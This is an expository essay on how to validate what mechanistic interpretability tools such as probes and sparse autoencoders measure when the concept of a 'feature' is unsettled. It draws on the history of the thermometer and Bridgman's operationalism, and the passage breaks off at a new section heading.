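# Validating what interpretability tools measure when the target concept is unsettled

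## What interpretability tools claim to measure, and why checking them is hard

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the computations inside it. The field exists because these networks are trained rather than written by hand. Developers design a procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and in almost all cases nobody knows what algorithm results. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues from many laboratories and universities (2025) set a practical standard for understanding that algorithm. Under this standard, someone who understands a network's mechanisms can use that knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to control it.

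Interpretability tools produce measurements, often very precise ones, which researchers report as discoveries of "features", "circuits" or "representations". Researchers have not agreed on what any of these words means. Except in small artificial networks, they also have no known feature to test a new tool on, so they cannot check it as a chemist would check a new scale with a known weight.

### Activations, neurons and directions

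A very small network could be trained to name the object in a picture. Each picture shows one egg or cube, which is either red or blue. A hidden layer of two units, called neurons, sits between the pixels and the output word. For each picture, each neuron computes one number, called its activation. (In a language model, a neuron has one activation for every position in the text, roughly one per word.) Training might produce these activations: (1, 1) for a red cube, (1, −1) for a red egg, (−1, 1) for a blue cube and (−1, −1) for a blue egg. The first neuron would then track colour, and the second would track shape.

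Two numbers also define a point on a plane, so we can examine directions in the plane as well as single neurons. In this network, redness lies along the first axis. If we rotate the four points by 45 degrees, a red egg sits at (1.4, 0), a red cube at (0, 1.4), a blue cube at (−1.4, 0) and a blue egg at (0, −1.4). Neither neuron alone tracks colour any more, but the diagonal direction still does, because the two activations add up to 1.4 for anything red and −1.4 for anything blue.

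Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the architecture. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which encourages features to align with the axes during training. Other parts of a network have no such step, so the architecture favors no direction over another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mostly reserves the word "neuron" for axes in the first kind of layer.

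Even there, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen with a network that squeezes five artificial inputs into two numbers and then tries to rebuild all five:

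h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

x is the list of five inputs, h is the pair of activations, W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each input's importance. When the inputs are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each input is zero 80% of the time, it keeps four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so one active input also causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. ReLU can filter out small errors like this as long as few inputs are active at once.

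The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions. Superposition is still unproven in large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and ablations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. For the picture network, a researcher would record the two activations for many pictures, label each picture red or blue, and train the classifier on this data. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example from language, in which a probe uses activations from a model's twelfth layer to predict with 92% accuracy whether a text is positive or negative. Such a result shows that information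 about sentiment is available in that layer, but not whether later layers use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rebuild the activations of the model under study from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry has a direction in activation space. Researchers usually name an entry after whatever is common to the inputs that activate it most strongly. Many call these entries "latents" because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, "feature" already has several meanings.

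Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network's activations to see how the output changes. If someone sets the first neuron of the picture network to zero, and the network then confuses red with blue but still tells eggs from cubes, the neuron matters for naming colours. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the researcher has changed the activations and observed the effect, but it covers only one kind of edit on the inputs tried.

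### What researchers mean by "feature"

Three papers from the winter of 2025–26 use the word "feature" for three different things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025), features are human-interpretable properties that activations encode. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature is a unit in an SAE's layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the word for directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. Joshi and colleagues list two more uses, the individual neuron and the node in a circuit. They choose a purely geometric definition, which counts any subspace as a feature, whether or not it is meaningful.

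These choices of object reflect a disagreement about what makes something a feature. On one view, a trained network implements an algorithm, and features are that algorithm's variables and basic operations, like those recovered by reverse-engineering a compiled program. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, hold the related view that features are the units of a network's representations that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. Such basic elements are hard to establish even in a small network. When researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, it learned a method based on Fourier transforms that they understood only afterwards. Their accounts of one of its layers then kept changing, from multiplying sines and cosines to approximating an integral.

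In practice, researchers usually use a weaker definition, in which a feature is a noticeable property of the input, such as the language of a text, that the network represents in a way they can manipulate with sensible results. Barez and colleagues similarly define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They add that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only place where the model encodes refusal, or may capture only part of it. A feature in this sense may therefore not be a primitive of any algorithm.

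Theoretical work often skips the question. In the five-input network above, the features are the five input numbers, so the experimenters can compare the network's layout with a known answer. The experiment cannot show what the corresponding features would be in a language model.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. They rejected counting any function of the input as a feature, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. They also rejected limiting features to properties that humans understand, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure no human has yet noticed. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and called this definition "slightly circular". It works for detectors of curved lines, which researchers have found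 as single neurons in many vision networks. It helps little with features that researchers have seen only in superposition, which Elhage and colleagues say is the much more common case. They also argued against settling on a definition too early, citing the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how often mathematicians revise definitions during research. Sharkey and colleagues similarly hold that even a confused concept can be useful in practice.

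### Vehicles, contents, representations and circuits

Some of the confusion comes from conflating the vehicle of a representation with its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow this distinction from the philosophy of mind in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries information, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what the vehicle is about, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher who reports finding a bridge feature may mean a direction in activation space or a property of the input. Evidence about one does not settle questions about the other, so a researcher can locate a vehicle precisely and still be wrong about its content.

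In the picture network, for example, the first neuron reads 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones. The natural label is "red", but "not blue" fits the readings equally well because every object in the pictures is red or blue. If whoever took the photographs used warmer light for the red objects, "warm light" fits too. Philosophers have debated for decades what would make one of these the right content. Candidate answers appeal to the inputs that cause the neuron's state, the behaviour it leads to, the examples used in training, or its relations to other internal states.

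"Representation" also has a strict and a loose use. In the strict use, a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so guide suitable behaviour. In machine learning, the word often means any pattern of activations in a network's intermediate layers, whatever its role. A successful probe shows that such a pattern carries information. What else the strict use requires is disputed, but on most accounts the system must at least use the information.

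A circuit is roughly a set of network components, and connections between them, that carries out a behaviour, but "carries out" can mean different things. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph whose components jointly contribute to a behaviour. They also describe two research programmes with narrower aims. One looks for the smallest set of components that is enough to reproduce a behaviour across a dataset. The other traces how features interact to produce the output for a single input.

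These aims can lead to different circuits. Suppose a network has two components, A and B, that do the same job, and either is enough on its own. A circuit defined as everything that contributes includes both, while a circuit defined as the smallest set that suffices could be either A or B. A researcher who ablates one component at a time will see no effect from either, and may conclude that neither is involved.

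### One layer, three descriptions

Whether a measurement is correct can depend on the definition chosen. Suppose the first version of the picture network, before the rotation, has a third neuron. This neuron carries small amounts of other information that helps a little in naming objects, such as whether the surface is furry or slightly translucent. A researcher runs twenty pictures through the network to count the layer's features.

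Two directions can describe the twenty pictures, one for redness and one for cubeness, so that a red egg is +1 on redness and −1 on cubeness. Four directions can also describe them, one for each kind of object, so that a red egg is an amount of "red egg". A third option is to use twenty directions, one for each picture.

| Description | Directions in the dictionary | Directions active per picture | What it leaves out |
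|---|---|---|---|
| Two properties | 2 | 2 | Fur and translucency |
| Four objects | 4 | 1 | Differences between pictures of the same kind |
| Twenty pictures | 20 | 1 | Nothing, for these twenty pictures |

A tool designed to keep few directions active will return the four objects, even though the two properties seem the more obvious answer, especially if somebody set the network's weights by hand to work that way. If red eggs also tend to be furry, the four-object description has a second advantage, because its "red egg" direction can include some fur. If the tool is also designed to push the error towards zero, and has enough directions available, it will return the twenty pictures instead. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same end point for real SAEs, where making the dictionary ever larger and sparser leads, in the limit, to one latent per data point. They regard this as clearly less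 interpretable.

Neither probing nor overwriting activations settles whether the network represents properties or objects. One straight line separates the red objects from the blue ones, and another separates the red cubes from everything else, so a probe for "red" and a probe for "red cube" both score 100%. A researcher who overwrites activations to turn a red egg into a blue egg can describe the edit as changing redness from 1 to −1, or as removing "red egg" and adding "blue egg". Both descriptions specify the same change to the first two neurons, with the same effect on colour and shape.

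The descriptions differ on new kinds of input. Suppose the network is shown a red ball and the first two neurons read (1, 0). On the two-property description, the layer represents something red that is neither egg-shaped nor cube-shaped. On the four-object description, it represents half a red cube and half a red egg. A tool that returns the four objects is wrong if the goal was to find the variables that the network computes with, and predictions based on its output may fail on unfamiliar pictures. The same output is right if the goal was to sort inputs into groups that the network treats alike, and it helps a tester check the network's behaviour group by group. Even one direction per data point can be the right level of detail where a network has memorised facts, as it probably has with celebrities' birthdays.

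Researchers disagree about whether one of these descriptions is the true one. Sharkey and colleagues write of carving a network "at its joints", which suggests that it has real divisions to find. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single natural decomposition. They judge a decomposition by how well it serves a purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception, much as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. The disagreement affects what counts as an error when checking a tool. On the first view, a tool errs when it misses the network's actual parts, whereas on the second, researchers must specify the tool's purpose before they can tell whether it has erred.

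### The circle

In psychologists' terms, a construct is the property that a measurement is supposed to capture, such as temperature, anxiety, or a feature in a network. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a measurement supports the conclusions people draw from it about the construct. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable, but its readings do not support conclusions about true weight. Similarly, an SAE that finds the same latents in every training run would be reliable even if those latents were not features.

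Validity concerns conclusions, so the same result can be valid evidence for a modest claim but poor evidence for a bold one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If activations in a layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model represents refusal there. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that this intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that it acts on the single mechanism behind refusal.

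The bolder conclusions are hard to establish because the obvious check is circular. It compares the tool's output with the features the network really has, but finding those features requires a tool that detects them, and that tool needs checking too.

The same circularity appears in much older sciences. Cupples's *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* finds it in the measurement of both temperature and quality of life. Building a thermometer requires knowing how a liquid's volume depends on temperature, when there is not yet a way to measure temperature. Physicists eventually made progress by checking which instruments gave self-consistent readings, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* separates an instrument's indication, such as a number on a display, from the measurement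 outcome, which is a claim about the object. Inferring the outcome from the indication always requires assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings. If the target is vaguely defined, that adds uncertainty to the result beyond any fault in the instrument. For example, an SAE latent's activation of 3.2 is an indication, while the claim that the network is representing redness is an outcome, and it is uncertain partly because "representing" is vague.

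This circularity also makes failures hard to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. When a test fails, the parts or the descriptions may be wrong. They report that SAEs often lack a small set of latents for a concept that researchers care about, and they list several possible reasons. The dictionary may be too small. The text used to train the SAE may be too narrow. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them. Or the network may not use the same concepts as the researchers, in which case the SAE is working as intended and the researchers were wrong to expect those latents. To rule out that last possibility, researchers would need another way to find out which concepts the network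 has.

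## The thermometer: building an instrument before temperature was defined

In the early 1600s, natural philosophers began building instruments to compare heat and cold. They had no definition of temperature and no trusted thermometer to check a new one against. By the 1850s, physicists had a definition that did not depend on any particular instrument, and they could correct real thermometers to match it closely. Historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang traces how this happened in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of its historical readings.

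Inferring temperature (X) from something observable (Y), such as the height of a column of mercury, requires a law X = f(Y), but nobody can test that law without already having values of X. Chang calls this circularity the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" means law-like. With a sparse autoencoder, Y is a latent's activation, X is what the network represents, and f is the assumed relationship between them.

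### Touch, and instruments that only rank

People first compared temperatures by touch, which is inconsistent. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The first instruments, which Chang calls thermoscopes, used a fluid that visibly expands when it warms. They could show which of two things was hotter, but not by how much.

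People trusted thermoscopes because the readings roughly matched what they felt, but the readings soon contradicted some of those sensations. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used one to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer. Chang asks how an instrument can correct the sensations that gave people a reason to trust it. He answers that a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough overall, but can correct it in particular cases. People could therefore keep trusting a thermoscope that disagreed with the hand about well water, though they would have had no reason to trust one that ranked ice as hotter than boiling water.

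Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, objects that the thermoscope did not correct sensation. How warm something feels depends on its temperature, its material, its surface, the movement of the air and the state of the person's body. Metal and wood left outside on a winter night have the same temperature, but the metal feels colder. On Norsen's account, the first thermoscope makers thought they were measuring felt warmth. This worked for comparing two glasses of water, because the other causes were the same for both. Comparisons in which those causes differed showed the makers that their instruments responded to only one of the causes, and the concept of temperature developed from that discovery.

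On either account, Sagredo's contemporaries had to give up a belief about wells. Norsen's version adds the possibility, important for any young science, that an instrument may work well and still measure something narrower than the concept its makers had in mind.

### Finding something that stays put

To put numbers on a thermoscope, people needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that nobody could tell what the degrees on existing thermometers meant, because each workshop marked them by its own standard. The NYU slides list some of the fixed points proposed for a common standard: the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, the heat of blood, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water a person could bear with a still hand. An experimenter could test a proposed fixed point without numbers, for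 example by marking the level of a thermoscope in melting ice, repeating the test another day, and checking whether the column came back to the mark.

Boiling water became the usual upper fixed point, but the temperature at which it boiled turned out to vary. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s that shows two boiling points, at about 204°F, where water "begins to boyle", and at 212°F, where it "boyles vehemently". The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air made water boil too early. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled off explosively. In the 1810s the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at exactly 100°C in a metal one. Chang tried these experiments in a modern laboratory.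 He found differences of up to 3°C between vessels of different materials, and his airless water reached 108 or 109°C.

Chang's companion piece, *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* (University of Cambridge), explains why these results did not undermine the thermometers used to obtain them, which had been calibrated on the assumption that water boils at one temperature. The extreme temperatures occurred only before boiling began, and the highest De Luc recorded in water that was actually boiling was 103°C. In everyday practice, dissolved air and slightly dirty vessels prevented most of the remaining variation. In 1777, a Royal Society committee recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, where the reading hardly changed with the water's depth or how fast it boiled.

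Nobody had a good explanation for why the temperature of steam was so steady. Around 1880 the Scottish physicist John Aitken found that steam without dust can cool below its normal condensing temperature and remain steam. The steam point had been steady only because ordinary air is dusty and no one had filtered it. Experimenters could therefore build on a reference they did not understand, as long as they kept to the conditions under which it happened to hold.

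### Two fixed points and many scales

A thermometer maker can use melting ice and steam as fixed points, mark them 0 and 100 on the tube, and divide the distance between the marks into a hundred equal steps. This assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. Liquids differ in how evenly they expand, so thermometers that agree at both ends disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. The fixed points cannot settle which is right, because all three thermometers were marked to read correctly there.

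De Luc tried to settle it in 1772 by mixing water. If equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees are stirred together without losing heat, the mixture should be at 50. More generally, a weight m₁ at temperature t₁ and a weight m₂ at t₂ should give

t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

A good thermometer, then, reads t, the calculated temperature. De Luc used a scale with 80 degrees between ice and boiling water. At a calculated temperature of 40, mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

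The formula assumes that water takes up the same amount of heat per degree at every temperature. Suppose it takes 10% more heat per degree in the lower half of the scale than in the upper half. An equal mixture of freezing and boiling water would then settle at about 38.2 on De Luc's scale, not at 40. Mercury would read slightly too high, and olive oil would be as close to the truth as mercury. De Luc could rule this out only by measuring how much heat water takes up per degree, which required a thermometer he could already trust. The theories of the time did not help, because they disagreed. John Dalton argued that the true temperatures of such mixtures were higher than De Luc's figures, and René-Just Haüy's account implied that they were lower.

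In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived from theory alone that air at constant pressure expands in exact proportion to its temperature, which would make air the right substance for a thermometer. His derivation treated heat as a material substance called caloric. Physicists later gave up caloric, but air thermometers come very close to the modern scale. So a theory can lead to the right choice of instrument even if it is wrong about what the instrument measures.

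### Regnault's comparability test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed much less theory. He asked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other, a property he called comparability, rather than which type gave the true temperature. The procedure was to build several thermometers of one type that differed in some detail, calibrate them all at the same two fixed points, and compare their readings away from those points. If the readings disagreed, the type failed.

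For mercury thermometers, the detail he varied was the glass. The mercury column shows how much the mercury has expanded relative to its container, which also expands. With an air thermometer as the common reference, he obtained these readings in degrees Celsius:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
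| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 150.15 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – |

At 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 were 6.5 degrees apart. For air thermometers, Regnault varied the density of the air. One instrument held air at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point, and the other held air at 583:

| Denser air | Thinner air | Gap |
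|---|---|---|
| 95.57 | 95.57 | 0.00 |
| 155.99 | 155.82 | 0.17 |
| 212.25 | 212.27 | 0.02 |
| 281.07 | 280.85 | 0.22 |
| 339.68 | 339.39 | 0.29 |

Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 degrees.

The test's main assumption, which Chang calls the principle of single value, is that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers at the same temperature read 354 and 360.5, at least one is wrong. We can't tell which from their type, so "what a mercury thermometer reads" cannot define a scale. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove the principle. It is part of what people mean by a real quantity. De Luc had to assume much more, namely that heat is conserved in mixing and that water takes it up evenly.

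Passing Regnault's test proves much less than failing it. Suppose every air thermometer reads g(T) when the true temperature is T, where g is some curve with g(0) = 0 and g(100) = 100. All of them will agree, whatever the shape of g between and beyond those points. The test can show that instruments of one type do not share a single g, but it cannot show that a shared g is a straight line. Two types could also pass while disagreeing with each other, and the test would give no way to choose between them. It was also possible that no type would pass.

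The result also depends on what counts as a type. When Regnault compared an air thermometer with a sulphur dioxide one, their readings differed by almost 3 degrees at about 320 degrees, so gas thermometers, taken as one type, failed the test that air thermometers passed. Even among air thermometers, he could have kept varying other details indefinitely. Mapping Ignorance notes that somebody eventually had to judge that the agreement was good enough to work with.

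Regnault's air thermometers contained mercury thermometers, which measured the temperature of the air in thin connecting tubes. He was therefore relying on a type of instrument he had himself discredited. Chang defends this partly on the grounds that the tubes held little air and the mercury readings were not far wrong at those temperatures. He also argues that the test checked the final readings, so Regnault did not have to justify every component beforehand.

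### Temperature without a substance

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, accepted Regnault's results and agreed that the air thermometer was the most dependable instrument available. But its degrees were defined by the expansion of one kind of substance, so he called its scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference".

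Thomson used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. A steam engine does work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam or on air. Thomson therefore proposed defining the degree so that one unit of heat, passing down through one degree in a perfect engine, does the same amount of work at any point on the scale.

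A perfect engine has no friction and never lets heat flow across a difference in temperature, so nobody can build one. Thomson connected his definition to real readings by calculating what such an engine would do with steam, for which Regnault had good data. In the notation of the NYU slides,

W/H = ∫ ((1 − σ)/k) (dp/dt) dt

W is the work, H the heat, t the reading of an air thermometer and p the pressure of the steam at that reading. The heat needed to form a unit volume of steam is k, and σ is the density of steam divided by that of water. Thomson made the new scale agree with the air thermometer at 0 and 100, but the two differed elsewhere. A reading of 20 on the air thermometer became 22.2 on the new scale, and 200 became 180.4. Regnault had not yet published the densities of steam, so Thomson had to estimate them from gas laws, which he warned might be badly wrong at high temperatures.

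The definition had a deeper fault. Carnot's theory treated heat like the water that drives a water-wheel, all of which flows out at the bottom. In 1848 Thomson still thought it "probably impossible" to turn heat into work, though he mentioned in a footnote that James Joule of Manchester disagreed. By 1851 Joule had won him over. An engine turns part of its heat into work and gives out only the rest. In 1854 Thomson published a new definition:

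T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Q₁ is the heat a perfect engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. Suppose such an engine, running between steam and melting ice, takes in 1,366 units of heat and gives out 1,000. The steam point is then 1.366 times the ice point. If we set 100 degrees between them, ice melts at about 273 degrees above absolute zero and the steam point is about 373.

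Neither of Thomson's definitions refers to any substance, but they give very different scales. The zero of the 1854 scale is about 273 degrees below the melting point of ice, and that same point is infinitely far down on the 1848 scale. Making temperature independent of particular instruments was not enough to determine a single definition.

The new definition also had to be connected to instruments that people could build. Thomson could show that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would read absolute temperature exactly, provided that all the heat such a gas absorbs as it expands at constant temperature turns into work. To measure how far real gases depart from this ideal, he and Joule let gas flow through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would keep its temperature, but they expected a real one to cool slightly, and they used the size of the change to work out how to correct a thermometer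 filled with real gas. For air, the corrections were only about 0.04 of a degree at 40 degrees and 0.41 at 300.

Even these corrections involve a circle. A later version of the gas law, which the slides date to 1887, reads

pv = (1 − φ)RT,  with φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

Here v is the volume of the gas, R is a constant, p₀ is standard pressure, T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice and φ is the gas's departure from the ideal. To calculate φ, physicists need the absolute temperature T, which φ is supposed to help them find. They can start by using the uncorrected air reading for T, then calculate φ, correct the thermometer and repeat with the corrected value. A correction of 0.04 of a degree at 40°C changes φ by about one part in 2,600, so the next correction is about a ten-thousandth of a degree. Joule and Thomson stopped after one round. Chang argues that, in principle, they should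 have shown that the corrections keep shrinking for every gas and bring all gas thermometers to the same values.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Researchers start with a concept and an instrument they know are imperfect, use them to build better ones, and then use the better ones to correct the originals.

| New standard | What people relied on to build it | Earlier belief they corrected |
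|---|---|---|
| Thermoscope | Feelings of hot and cold | Well water is warmer in winter |
| Steam point | Thermometers calibrated in boiling water | Boiling water always has the same temperature |
| Air thermometer above 100°C | Two fixed points, and mercury thermometers in the apparatus | Mercury thermometers all share one scale |
| Thomson's 1854 definition | His 1848 definition and Joule's experiments | An engine gives out all the heat it takes in |
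| Corrected gas thermometer | Uncorrected air readings | Air expands in exact proportion to temperature |

Each standard in the middle column could be wrong as long as it was steady enough for its errors to show up. If mercury readings had varied by ten degrees from day to day, Gay-Lussac could not have noticed the 1.2-degree difference between glass and metal.

Some errors did not show up from inside a single method. When Johann Gmelin travelled in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, his thermometer fell to −120°F, and he trusted it over his senses. In fact the mercury had frozen. To fix the freezing point of mercury properly, people needed instruments that did not depend on mercury. In 1837 Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer with a thermocouple, which measures temperature through an electric current at the junction of two metals. According to the NYU slides, the thermocouple put the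 freezing point at −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. (For potters' kilns, far above the range of mercury, the search for agreement was much messier.)

### Why agreement should count

Pouillet could not check any of his instruments against the true temperature, so it is not obvious why their agreement should justify trusting them. On Chang's reading, a measurement is justified by how well it fits with everything else people believe and do. The air thermometer, the thermocouple and the alcohol thermometers support each other, with no further foundation. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, quotes Chang as writing that truth in the sense of correspondence to reality "is beyond our reach". Later methods can still improve on earlier ones by standards such as consistency and precision, but Chang does not describe this as getting closer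 to the truth.

Other readers of the same history think coherence matters because it is evidence of a common cause. Air and alcohol expand, currents change, ice melts and skin feels warm, all more or less together. A single underlying property would explain why. This reading also helps explain why people prefer ordinary temperature to, say, its 2.7th power, which would track the same events. They are looking for the property with the simplest relations to the rest.

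The two readings give different weight to the same results. If coherence itself justifies a measurement, agreement among ten air thermometers already provides some justification. If agreement matters as evidence of a common cause, ten air thermometers are little better than one, because they would all share any error that comes from air. Adding a thermocouple would then provide more evidence than adding another air thermometer.

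Isaac takes a position between the two. He accepts the loops that Chang describes, but argues that numbers leave less room for adjustment than categories do. Scientists can redraw the boundary of "bird" to fit an awkward animal, but they cannot change the distance between 100 and 101.2, so readings converge only if the world is stable where people measure it. He concludes that successful measurements reveal real stable points, such as the boiling point, even if the theory of what those points are later changes.

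Isaac's main example also shows a limit of convergence. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, using methods as different as observing the jiggling of tiny grains in water, charged drops of oil and the blue of the sky. The agreement between their results supports the value, but it doesn't support the idea that matter consists of particles in the same way, because every method assumed that idea. Similarly, interpretability tools that all treat features as directions could agree without supporting that assumption. His argument also covers only numerical measurement. A claim such as "this latent is about bridges" is a classification, and researchers can keep it by adjusting what they count as being about bridges.

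One objection to the common-cause reading in particular is that two different properties can rise and fall together in every case tested. Felt warmth and temperature did so when people compared glasses of water, but diverged when they compared metal with wood. Mercury and air thermometers agree well between 0 and 100 degrees but diverge at much higher temperatures. In psychology, scores on many tests can correlate even when no single property underlies them. Agreement is still evidence, but its strength depends on how differently the instruments work and how wide a range of conditions they cover. Researchers in a new field usually do not know in advance which conditions would make their measures disagree.

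### How writers on AI use the analogy

Some writers on AI alignment have used the thermometer to criticise a popular plan for automating interpretability. In this plan, people examine parts of a network and write down what each part seems to do, and a second network learns to produce similar explanations. The critics compare this with training a network to imitate people's reports of how hot things feel to the touch, which would be quicker than having people touch things but would not produce a thermometer.

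On their account, a thermometer is useful partly because its output is a single number, which everyone understands in the same way and can compare with other numbers. The number also reliably predicts that when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading will cool and the other will warm, whatever they are made of. An equally good interpretability tool would give a simple output for some part of a network, and that output would reliably predict what happens across many different situations. Building one would first require discovering such a regularity, which is a scientific result rather than a choice of convenient format.

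This is a more demanding standard than Regnault's. A tool that always returned the same label for the same latent would be reproducible in his sense, but the label might be useless for predicting the network's behaviour on new inputs. Researchers can also apply this standard before they agree on what a feature is, just as people could check what happens when hot and cold things touch long before Thomson defined temperature.

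The same writers, and others who have taken up Chang's book, describe several limits to the comparison. One objection is that temperature and weight are measurable because they obey simple laws, and the properties that people care about in AI may not. A reply is that researchers have to discover which properties are natural to measure, and these may not be the ones they already had names for. An AI system's capability, for example, probably does not reduce to one number. One model may be better at programming and another at translating Latin, so any overall score depends on the choice of tasks. It is also unclear whether to measure the network alone or together with the software around it.

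The most serious difference may be that temperature stayed the same while people learned to measure it. De Luc in Geneva, Regnault in Paris and Chang in London studied the same property of water over a span of more than two centuries, so the later researchers could use or correct the earlier findings. AI systems change from year to year and from one architecture to the next. A procedure refined on today's models may need to be checked again on their successors, so researchers may never have time for the kind of long series of corrections that produced the thermometer.

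## Pressure gauges and kilns: the rule that a concept is its measuring operations

Early thermometer makers assumed that all their instruments measured one property, and they argued about which measured it best. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a rule that would have ended the argument. He wrote that a concept "is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations", meaning the operations used to measure it. Philosophers call this view operationalism. If it is right, checking a new instrument is no longer circular, because there is no separate property that the instrument could fail to measure.

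### Past the end of the gauge

Bridgman studied how materials behave under pressure. He designed a seal that the pressure itself tightened, and eventually reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, according to Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). To measure pressures above about 3,000 atmospheres, he had to devise and calibrate his own gauges (Kemble, Birch and Holton, *Bridgman, Percy Williams*, 1970).

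*Percy Williams Bridgman* (Kemble and Birch, 1970) describes how Bridgman measured high pressures. His primary gauge was a small piston that balanced the push of the fluid against a known force, so the pressure was that force divided by the piston's area. It worked up to 13,000 kilograms per square centimetre (one such unit is slightly less than an atmosphere). For everyday work he preferred a coil of manganin wire, because he could seal it inside the apparatus without leaks. Another researcher had found that the wire's electrical resistance changed in proportion to pressure up to 4,200 atmospheres. Bridgman compared the coil with his piston and found that this held to at least 12,000.

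He also needed a convenient fixed point for calibrating the coils, and chose the pressure at which mercury melts at 0°C. He put it at 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre. In 1963 other researchers obtained 7,715.6, so every measurement that depended on his figure probably had an error of about 1%.

Relativity gave Bridgman a second reason to worry about concepts that go beyond what can be measured. In 1914 he took over two electrodynamics courses after a colleague died, and he found the ideas behind the subject distressingly obscure. Physicists had always assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, but Einstein asked how anyone would find out. He proposed sending light from each event to the point midway between them and checking whether the beams arrive together. Observers moving relative to one another can follow this procedure correctly and disagree about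 whether the same two events were simultaneous.

Bridgman concluded that physicists had been using "at the same time" for distant events without settling what it meant. He thought that if they had asked which operations the phrase stood for, they would have been ready for Einstein's result before any experiment made them accept it.

### Length by rods and by light

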